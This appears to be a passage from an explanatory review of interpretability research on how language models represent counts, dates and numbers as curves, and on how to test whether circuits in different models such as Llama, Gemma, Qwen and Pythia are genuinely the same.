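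The steering experiments with a single direction show that controlling length doesn't require a helix. The helix account predicts more exactly that length should be proportional to 1/γ, provided the model stops when the curve has completed its turn and γ multiplies the speed. Chains at γ = 0.85 should then be about 18 per cent longer than normal, and chains at γ = 0.5 twice as long.

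## Why different models arrive at similar shapes, and where they do not

Language models from different companies differ in architecture but learn from similar text. If that text has a regular structure, models could develop similar curves without having similar circuits. For example, the vectors for the twelve months tend to form a circle both in language models and in much simpler systems that have no attention heads.

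### From word pairs to circles

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Dhruva Karkada, Daniel Korchinski and colleagues trace such curves to how often words appear near each other. They began with word embeddings, which give every word a single fixed vector. Methods such as word2vec learn these vectors only from pairs of words that occur close together. The argument has four steps:

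1. For two words *i* and *j*, compare how often they occur together, P(i, j), with how often they would do so by chance, P(i)P(j). The excess is M(i, j) = 2 [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)].
2. Word2vec approximately finds vectors whose dot products reproduce the table of these values.
3. For months, the excess depends almost entirely on how far apart the two months are. March and May exceed chance by about as much as September and November.
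4. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves, as in the 12-point example for Haiku's character count. The principal components of the month vectors are therefore sines and cosines of the time of year.

In Wikipedia, the excess falls roughly exponentially as months get further apart. In that case, the wave with *n* cycles per year has a variance proportional to

1 / (1 + π²σ²n²)

where σ is the distance over which the excess decays, measured in half-years. If that distance is three months, σ is 0.5, and the wave with one cycle has about three times the variance of the wave with two. A plot of the first two components therefore shows a circle, and the later components add ripples. Historical years work in a similar way, except that a timeline has two ends, so the curve doesn't close.

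To test this, the researchers trained word embeddings on English Wikipedia and recorded hidden states from the language model Gemma 2 2B. The predicted shapes matched both well. The irregularities are more informative than the overall match. In the word embeddings, the curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, which have unusually many articles. "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it moves towards its place on the circle over successive layers if the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

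The circle doesn't depend on texts that mention several months together. When Karkada and colleagues set the excess to zero for every pair of months, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in the right order. They recovered it from other words, such as "ski", which tends to appear near December, and "beach", which tends to appear near August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Removing a few entries from the table hardly matters because the time of year affects so much of the vocabulary.

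### What distance along a curve means

A related argument makes no assumption about how the model learned its vectors. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the dates of the year and the number of days separating them. They assume that each value has its own vector of length 1, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function *g* of the squared distance *d*². For two such vectors *u* and *v*,

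‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 u·v ≈ −2g′(0) d²

A small step *d* in the feature is therefore a step of √(−2g′(0)) × *d* along the curve. Adding up these steps shows that the length of the curve between two values is proportional to the distance between the values, however much the curve twists. For the curve with one and five cycles in the section on Haiku's character count, the similarity is about 1 − 6.5*d*² for small *d*, so the factor is √13, the same as the length found there.

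This gives a way to check which scale a model uses. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99), but recent years are further apart than early ones. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. Distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances on this scale, where the gap from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times the gap from 1900 to 1909. They tried this scale after the plain one had failed, so the close fit needs confirming on another model.

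The uneven spacing conflicts with the idea that only the gap between two years matters. However, the two studies used different models and different text, and web pages used for training probably contain far more about the 1990s than about the 1900s. The training data may therefore explain the uneven spacing too.

### How far the explanation reaches for character counts

The word-pair argument can't apply directly to the character count. The token "called" may end at character 42 on one line and at character 7 on the next. Word2vec gives it the same vector in both places, so the vector can't represent the count. A transformer has to compute the count from the preceding tokens. Karkada and colleagues cite the rippled curve Haiku uses for line breaking as an example, but they don't derive it. They acknowledge that their theory comes from word embeddings and doesn't explain how context changes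 a representation.

Their argument about seasonal words may also apply to character counts. The season influences which words appear in a text, though the text often doesn't state it. Similarly, the character count influences whether a line break comes next. Counts of 42 and 43 have nearly the same effect, but a count of 100 has a very different one, so training any model to wrap text should favour similar vectors for neighbouring counts. That would produce an ordered curve. The ripples could come from packing many values into few dimensions, as Gurnee and colleagues propose. The analogy is loose, because the season affects thousands of words and the count mainly affects one token. Even if it holds, it doesn't explain how attention heads build the count or compare it with the line width.

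To test whether the text shapes the curve, researchers could train two copies of a small transformer, one on text wrapped mostly at 60 characters and the other on text wrapped mostly at 100. If the training text affects how models represent character counts the way the world wars affect how they represent years, each copy should separate counts most finely near its own usual width.

So far, similar curves in Llama, Gemma and Qwen are only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because models trained on similar text might develop such curves even without one. Different training data can also make the curves differ. For example, CodeParrot shares GPT-2's architecture, but its position vectors don't match GPT-2's.

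### A Fourier peak without a usable number

Numbers allow a stricter test of whether similar-looking representations are equally useful. Llama 3's tokenizer has a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put the vectors for these tokens in numerical order, applied Fourier analysis and found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. This means that part of the vector repeats every two, five or ten numbers.

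The same peaks appeared in every system the researchers examined, including transformers, other kinds of language model and word embeddings. The peaks appeared even when they replaced each number's vector with the number's frequency in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 53 or 197.

To see whether a peak means that a model has sorted numbers by their last digit, Fu and colleagues trained several models of about 300 million parameters or fewer on the same 10 billion tokens. They then trained linear probes to read the last digit from each number's vector. They report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for guessing:

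κ = (accuracy − 1/10) / (1 − 1/10)

The probe's score is 0 at chance and 100 per cent for perfect accuracy. The probe scored 85 per cent on the transformer, which means it got about 87 per cent of the numbers right. One of the other models was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size state. Its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's, but the probe did no better than chance on it.

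Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen. A small version of their example uses the numbers 0 to 99 and a vector with only one coordinate:

e = A × (last digit) + B × (tens digit)

Suppose *A* is 1 and *B* is 0.01. Then 42 lies at 2.04 and 92 at 2.09, and all numbers ending in 2 lie between 2.00 and 2.09. Nine cuts along the line separate the ten last digits perfectly.

Suppose instead that *B* is 10. The coordinate is then the number itself, and the last digits are mixed along the line. A linear probe for ten digits can cut the line into at most ten stretches, so it can classify at most 19 of the 100 numbers correctly, compared with 10 by guessing. Yet the Fourier power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the average coordinate for each last digit. In both cases, for example, numbers ending in 3 lie on average 1 above numbers ending in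 2.

With more numbers, the best possible accuracy gets as close to chance as one likes, however large the power. The other half of the theorem concerns zero power. The averages for all last digits then coincide, and a probe fitted by logistic regression, as theirs were, has nothing to learn from. (A different linear rule might still beat chance, because two digits can have the same average but a different spread.)

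The example is an imperfect model of the LSTM because no peak would stand out. When the coordinate is just the number itself, the neighbouring frequencies are about as strong as the one at period 10. For a more realistic example, suppose that each number from 0 to 999 has a coordinate equal to its last digit plus a random error with a standard deviation of 20. The wave with period 10 then has on average about seven times the power of its neighbours, because Fourier analysis combines all 1,000 numbers and most of the error cancels. A probe, which has to classify one number at a time, would be right only about 12 per cent of the time.

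Fu and colleagues found the direction that best separates the last digits in the real models, then compared the distance between digits along it with the scatter within each digit. The ratio of distance to scatter was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer.

Plots of character counts also combine many tokens, so they can mislead in the same way. This may have happened with Gemma-3-4B, whose averages form a tidy curve even though a linear probe predicts the count poorly from single tokens.

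### What makes the digits readable

To find out which information in the text matters, Fu and colleagues changed what the transformer could learn from. The peaks remained after every change, but the probe failed after at least one.

| Change in training | What the model loses | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85% |
| At most eight numbers can interact | Some links between numbers | 77% |
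| Context of 64 tokens | More distant context | 72% |
| No two numbers can interact | All links between numbers | 45% |
| Context of two tokens | Nearly all context | 41% |
| Numbers taken from other documents | Links between numbers and the words around them | 29% |
| Numbers drawn at random by frequency | Everything except how common each number is | Chance |

The last row shows most clearly that number frequencies alone are enough to produce the peaks, but that the model must train on numbers in context to sort them by last digit. Context also seems to help with arithmetic. When both models were trained further on addition, the original learned faster than the one trained on random numbers. But the random numbers probably damaged other knowledge too, so this doesn't show that the sorting caused the difference.

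Architecture matters too, even among models that read one token at a time. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two newer recurrent designs, reached kappas of 70 to 80 per cent. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four didn't help, but adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised its kappa for the last digit from chance to 39 per cent. Its kappa for telling odd numbers from even ones reached 85 per cent.

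The effect of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, depended on the architecture. For the transformer, a recent optimizer called Muon gave 85 per cent and the more common AdamW gave 72. For Mamba-2, AdamW did slightly better, with 80 per cent against 77 for Muon.

The researchers also found that transformers trained from scratch on addition alone can learn the last digit. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split each number into groups of three digits, so each token of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry. These models learned to separate last digits almost perfectly with either optimizer. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the Fourier peaks varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance.

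The number system determines which periods appear. In another addition experiment, models that worked in base 15 had readable remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

Today's large models do agree, though mainly on the remainders that the decimal system makes prominent. Fu and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and all had a kappa above 98 per cent for division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 7, only DeepSeek-V3 did well, with 84 per cent.

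### Equal accuracy, different methods

Models can also behave identically while keeping track of a quantity in different ways. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) studied a task in which a network sees between 1 and 20 tokens, then a signal, and must produce the same number of response tokens before it stops. As with the countdown in Llama, the network must know how many tokens are left. The data doesn't include the number explicitly. The researchers left the counts 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to check that the networks could generalise.

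They trained LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units), which are similar types of recurrent network, and small transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. Every model they analysed was correct more than 99 per cent of the time.

A network could do this task with counters in at least two ways. It could use one counter that goes up with each token it sees and down with each response, and stop at zero. Or it could keep separate counts of tokens seen and responses given, and stop when they are equal. The single counter stores the remaining distance directly, while the two counters resemble Haiku's character count and line width.

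To test whether the networks used one counter or two, Grant and colleagues searched for a rotation of the hidden state that would isolate a counter in a few coordinates. They copied those coordinates from one sequence into another. If a network has seven responses left and receives a counter value of three, it should produce three more. In the recurrent networks, a single counter predicted the results better than two separate ones. The predictions became less reliable for larger numbers, so the counter is not as exact as a variable in a computer program.

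The transformers used no running counter. At every step, they went back over the whole sequence and worked out the balance again. In the simplest form of this method, the attention head attends equally to all the relevant tokens, and each of the *n* tokens in the original set contributes +1 while each of the *k* responses so far contributes −1. The output is then

(n − k) / (n + k)

which reaches zero exactly when the two numbers match. Grant and colleagues tested this account on a transformer with one layer and no position encoding. They changed the attention sum as if the sequence contained more responses or more original tokens, and the network stopped where the account predicted every time.

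In two-layer transformers with rotary encoding, researchers replaced the latest token's whole hidden state after the first layer with one from a different sequence. In a recurrent network, this would transfer all the information the network has stored about the sequence so far. The transformers continued the original sequence in 96 per cent of trials, so they were not relying on a total stored in that state.

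These transformers also relied partly on token position, which normally indicates how many tokens have gone by. When filler tokens in the training sequences broke this link, the summing account predicted the effects of interventions in 94 per cent of trials, up from 80 per cent.

A shallow transformer can't keep a running total for long. To update the total at one token, it has to read the total at the previous token from a lower layer, so each update uses one layer. With two layers, it can make only two updates in a row.

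Haiku is much deeper, but its counting heads avoid the same limit by attending to many tokens at once, which gives a good character count after only two layers. So finding a count in a model's hidden state doesn't show that the model produced it by adding each new token to the previous count.

A successful intervention does not always show which method a model uses. In one version of the task, the original tokens and the responses were identical, and the search for separate coordinates worked poorly in the GRUs. When Grant and colleagues then allowed any invertible linear map instead of only a rotation, interventions based on one counter succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time, and so did interventions based on two. The single counter is the difference between the other two, so a flexible enough map can convert one description into the other.

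## What comparing circuits across models can establish

Two models that wrap text equally well may have little else in common. Whether they do it "the same way" depends on what we compare, and each comparison needs its own test.

| What the models share | Test |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Give both models the same prompts and compare their output probabilities |
| A decodable quantity | Train a probe for the quantity on each model and test it on new text |
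| Shape | Rotate one model's averages onto the other's and measure the mismatch that remains |
| Causal role | Replace the quantity in each model and check that the outputs change in the same way |
| Steps | Match the models' components and compare what each one reads, writes and contributes |
| Exchangeable parts | Fit a map between the hidden states, move a value from one model to the other, and check that the second model uses it |

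Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the next:

- A model that has memorised a wrapped copy of the Gettysburg Address can break its lines correctly without counting characters.
- Equal probe scores don't imply the same shape, and the same shape doesn't imply the same use.
- If both models use the count, replacing 42 with 30 makes "aluminum" more likely in both, even if one builds the count with attention heads and the other mostly with MLPs.

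Models can even follow the same steps without having interchangeable parts. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers to add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to 0 after 52. All three learned to add by rotation, but they used different frequencies. A model with frequency *k* places the number *a* at the angle 2π*ka*/53. If one model used only *k* = 1 and another only *k* = 5, their coordinates would have zero correlation over the 53 numbers, and no linear map could convert one model's coordinates into the other's.

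Exchangeable parts don't imply matching steps either, because a model can use a count whichever way the other model computed it.

### Matching computations in different directions

Schiffman looks for directions along which the hidden states vary a lot and which strongly affect the output. A small set of these directions is a "core" if the model still performs the task with only those directions and fails without them.

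Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers, from different seeds, on sequences of four symbols in which each symbol's probability depends on the one before. Each model had 64-dimensional hidden states and a three-dimensional core. The cores were nearly perpendicular, with overlaps of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 0.05 (3/64) on average, so the location of each core seems arbitrary. But when two models were aligned with the best linear map, their core coordinates correlated at about 0.99.

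Schiffman also fitted a linear rule that predicts the next core state from the current one. The rule's eigenvalues, which describe how the states change from step to step, closely matched those of the process that generated the symbols.

These matches are less surprising than they look. If a core stores only the current symbol, it contains four points in three dimensions, the corners of a tetrahedron. A linear map with a shift can turn any tetrahedron into any other, so the correlation has to be close to 1. Now let *c*ᵢ be the point for symbol *i* and *T*ᵢⱼ the probability that symbol *j* follows it. The average next point is

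Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ cⱼ

Choosing different points changes the coordinates but not the probabilities, which determine the fitted rule's eigenvalues. The ablations show that the models depend on their cores, but almost any three-dimensional code for four symbols would have passed the comparison between models.

Count curves have a similar problem, although they contain many more points. PCA turns any long random walk into the same cosine waves, so a rotation would align two unrelated walks almost perfectly. To show that two models' count curves match for a more specific reason, researchers would have to compare their fit with the fit between random walks, because random points would be too weak a baseline.

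The number of dimensions is also an unreliable basis for comparison. When Schiffman kept training the addition models with weight decay, which penalises large weights, their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. More dimensions had to be removed to break the task, although the number sufficient to perform it stayed stable. Llama-3.1-8B uses three dimensions for the count and Claude 3.5 Haiku uses six, a difference that could similarly reflect how redundantly each model stores the count.

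Schiffman then studied six language models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B. In each, a single direction largely controlled whether a verb was singular or plural. In one example, flipping the hidden state along this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

Across prompts, the models' positions along this direction correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. Any two models that distinguish singular from plural would show some correlation, but the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effect of whether the subject and the distracting noun were singular or plural, so the similarity extends to finer differences between prompts.

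The most demanding test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In each model, Schiffman found one core at the repeated name and another at the last word, and fitted a linear operator to predict the second from the first. When the first core changed, a model's own operator predicted 77 per cent of the change in the second on average. An operator from another model, translated through maps fitted on ordinary activations, predicted 60 per cent of the change, but none of it when the alignment was shuffled.

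This is much stronger evidence than two similar plots. But the operator describes only the input and output of a stretch of the network, so different attention heads could perform the computation in between.

### Nine copies of Pythia

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set pass marks for several levels of agreement before testing them. The first models were two-layer transformers with about 104,000 parameters that track nested brackets. McCann trained one model and then four more from other seeds, each keeping the first model's input and output weights. The table compares the first model with each of the other four.

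| Test | Pass mark | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in output probabilities (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.00002 to 0.00019; three of four pass |
| Largest difference in weights after alignment (mean squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0.26 to 0.30; all fail |
| Correlation between the effects of removing each component | Above 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.69; all fail |

The models behave almost identically, yet a component that matters a lot in one may matter much less in another. But the correlation covers only ten components, and pairing the wrong heads would lower it even if the models took the same steps.

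McCann also trained a sparse autoencoder on one model's hidden states and applied it to another's. Inside the network, its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average hidden state. McCann then fitted a rotation between the two models on a single batch of text and rotated the hidden states before applying the autoencoder, which nearly restored its original accuracy. The same correction raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99 for transfers among nine versions of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds.

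The fitted rotations look random. For a rotation *R* in *d* dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R

where *I* is the identity, which leaves every vector in place. The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, which gives a distance of √(2 × 512) = 32.00 for Pythia's 512 dimensions. The measured average was 31.99. A direction that means something in one seed therefore has no particular meaning in another.

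The restored accuracy is weaker evidence about individual features. In the bracket models, the autoencoder also reconstructed random noise well when the noise had the same mean and covariance as the real hidden states. It explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in the noise, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for the rotated states. Most of the recovery could therefore come from aligning the directions of greatest variance.

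Checking whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models is more informative. In Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. A rotation explains part of the difference between seeds, but far from all of it.

A more common method is to train a separate autoencoder on each model and match the features by direction. Without any rotation, McCann found a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5 for at least 99 per cent of Pythia's features in the middle layers. Random rotations would be unlikely to produce this result, since the closest of 4,096 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.16. But if the autoencoders started from the same random weights, their directions might have stayed similar whatever the models had learned.

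Steering vectors are another way to test whether a direction keeps its meaning. McCann subtracted the average hidden states for two kinds of text and added the difference to other models. In the bracket models, the result depended on the vector:

- A vector for nesting depth had nearly the same effect in the other seeds, probably because the shared output weights fix its meaning.
- A vector for invalid sequences needed about four times the dose.
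- A vector for closing brackets had up to eight times as much effect on the other seeds as on the model it came from.

McCann calls the last case "inverted", although the term doesn't mean that the effect changed direction. In Pythia, where the seeds share no weights, all three vectors tested were "inverted", changing the other seeds' output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. KL divergence measures the size of a change but not whether a text became more positive or more negative, so the vectors may simply have disrupted the other models.

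McCann suggests rotating a vector before using it in another model. Unrotated vectors failed, which fits this advice, but the direct test is whether a rotated sentiment vector makes the other model's text more positive. Anyone moving a character count between models faces the same problem and would also need a map between hidden states of different sizes.

### Six models compare two numbers

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared a whole circuit across model families in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*. They asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", which every model answered with at least 98 per cent accuracy. To find the important heads, they swapped the two numbers and restored one head's output at a time from the original prompt. A score of 1 means restoring that head alone brings back the original preference between "Yes" and "No".

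| Model | Strongest head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In the Qwen models, one or two heads seem to produce the answer. In a plot of the first two principal components, the hidden states for "Yes" and "No" prompts overlap just before the layer containing these heads and separate just after it. In Llama and Gemma, the states separate before the layer of the strongest head, so that head can only pass on or amplify an existing signal. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the circuit is consistent within the Qwen family but not universal, and that Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many heads.

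The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose strongest head stands out from the next more clearly than Qwen2.5-7B's does. The evidence that Llama uses a different method therefore comes mainly from the PCA plots. These plots show only the two directions of greatest variance, so they would not show the answer if a Qwen model held it in a lower-variance direction at an earlier layer. A linear probe at each layer would show where the answer first becomes decodable in each model.

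Llama and Gemma are also the largest models in the study, so size and family change together.

### How much overlap means anything

Many studies compare circuits by counting the components they share. The usual score is the Jaccard index, the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits. Li and Subramani show why this score needs a baseline. Circuits for two different tasks in the same model had an average overlap of 0.56 when found with one search method, while circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 when found with two different methods.

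Suppose that a model has 300 components and that each circuit contains 30, including the same 20 general-purpose components that every task needs. If the circuits for two unrelated tasks, such as adding numbers and naming colours, share only those 20, they have 40 distinct components between them and an overlap of 20/40, or 0.5. Two random sets of 30 would share about 3 of 57, or 0.05. Compared with random sets, the two circuits therefore look closely related, although they share only the components that every task needs.

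The right comparison is with circuits for other tasks, found with the same method. For two models A and B, it would be

excess agreement = (same task in A and B) − (average for different tasks in A and B)

Similarity between the line-breaking circuits of Llama and Gemma is evidence about line breaking only if it exceeds the similarity between Llama's line-breaking circuit and Gemma's circuit for adding numbers. Comparing models also requires a way to pair their components, such as by relative depth or by what they attend to, and both similarity measurements must use the same pairing.

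Circuits made of smaller units are more specific to a task but vary more between examples of it. Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons. But neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit. When the units were whole heads and MLP blocks, the shared units made up 89 per cent with one search method and 78 per cent with the other.

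Low overlap between circuits can mislead too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. They used the same task with words from different frequency bands, from rarer to very common. Their search method removes connections one at a time and leaves out those whose loss hardly changes the output. They ran the search three times for each band, with fresh samples each time, to measure how much the circuits vary when only the samples change.

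In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different word-frequency bands overlapped by 0.37 on average, close to the 0.39 for repeated searches within the same band. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that rare and common words use separate mechanisms. Connections found for just one band also helped the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as they helped that one, depending on the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization".

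To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained six small transformers on a task in which one cue signals copying from the prompt and another signals recalling a memorised answer. Separate ablations confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and the tests detected this difference in all six models.

The overlap between repeated searches of one model is a practical ceiling for the overlap between models. If two searches of the same model have an overlap of 0.39, an overlap of 0.35 between two models is close to the most one could expect. To interpret an overlap between models, readers need both this ceiling and the score for unrelated tasks.

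How researchers test a circuit also affects how well it appears to work. Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, rather than just the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in the Pythia models. Two circuits tested this way could both seem to explain the behaviour even if neither did so on its own.

### Model families are not independent samples

Llama, Gemma and Qwen were trained on similar text, and all three are decoder-only transformers with rotary encoding. A result they share could therefore come from the data, the architecture or the task, so it is weaker evidence than a match between three unrelated systems would be.

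If *n* results have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. Five families with a correlation of 0.5 would count as about 1.7. Nobody knows the correlation for circuits, but the four Qwen models that agree in the study by Bhardia and colleagues are clearly not four separate confirmations.

Attention design is one possible common cause. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that models with grouped-query attention, the key-sharing design that Llama-3.1-70B uses, have more concentrated and stable circuits than models of similar size with standard attention. It compares Qwen2.5 with Pythia, which also differ in their training data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of attention design. Still, the result suggests caution about Llama's three countdown heads.

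Researchers could separate the effects of architecture and training text by training small models with different architectures on the same text, and then models with the same architecture on different text. They have done this for representations of numbers, but not for how models compare character count with line width.

### Looking for a known mechanism

Searching thousands of heads for one that looks like a boundary head can turn up matches by chance. If one unrelated head in a thousand passed the test, a search of all 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B would find about five false matches, while a search of a single layer would find 0.06 on average. Dunefsky and colleagues reduced this risk because their patching experiments pointed to layer 18 before they compared any curves.

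A researcher who is free to choose the unit, the offset, the token and the number of principal components has many chances to find a match, which further increases the risk of finding one by chance. Setting pass thresholds in advance, as McCann does, would help. So would running the same search on heads chosen for an unrelated task and reporting how many pass.

A failed search is harder to interpret. Bhardia and colleagues acknowledge that Llama and Gemma might have a circuit for comparing numbers that is spread over many components, but maintain that the mechanism isn't universal. Their results do show that not every model relies on one or two localised heads. They don't show that Llama and Gemma compare numbers by a different algorithm, since the same algorithm could be spread over many heads.

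Failing to find a mechanism in a model counts against the mechanism being shared only if the model performs the task well. GPT-2 places so few line breaks correctly that a missing boundary head would be weak evidence about universality. The method should also find a mechanism of the same kind in a model known to have one, and the researchers should report the smallest effect it could reliably detect. In the copying study, the test could reliably detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for a circuit's own frequency band, depending on the model, but it could have missed a smaller one.

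### Shared motifs with different parts

Schiffman argues that researchers should look for what stays the same across models instead of matching heads and neurons. On this view, the addition models share a mechanism because they all rotate points around circles, even though their frequencies differ. One could likewise argue that Haiku and Llama share a mechanism because both have heads that compare position with target length, even though those heads are in different layers and are used for different tasks.

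The reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim easier to satisfy. Every attention head compares a query with a key by a dot product, so a motif defined that loosely would be present in every transformer. A useful definition must exclude some possible models. For line breaking, it could require that the count and the width lie on smooth curves in mostly different directions, that a head's matrices bring the curves together, and that the head responds to the same remaining distance at every width. A model with a separate detector for each line width would not meet this definition, even if it wrapped text well.

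Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B would be good models for testing whether one model can use another's character count, because both are open and both represent the count along an ordered curve. Researchers could fit a map from Llama's hidden states to Qwen's on ordinary paragraphs, so that the map couldn't learn to match the counts from wrapped lines. They would then average Llama's hidden states at count 30, translate the result with the map, and insert it into Qwen at a token where the true count is 42. If the two models' codes are interchangeable, Qwen should act as if it had 12 more characters of room on the line. A map fitted on mismatched tokens should not have this effect.
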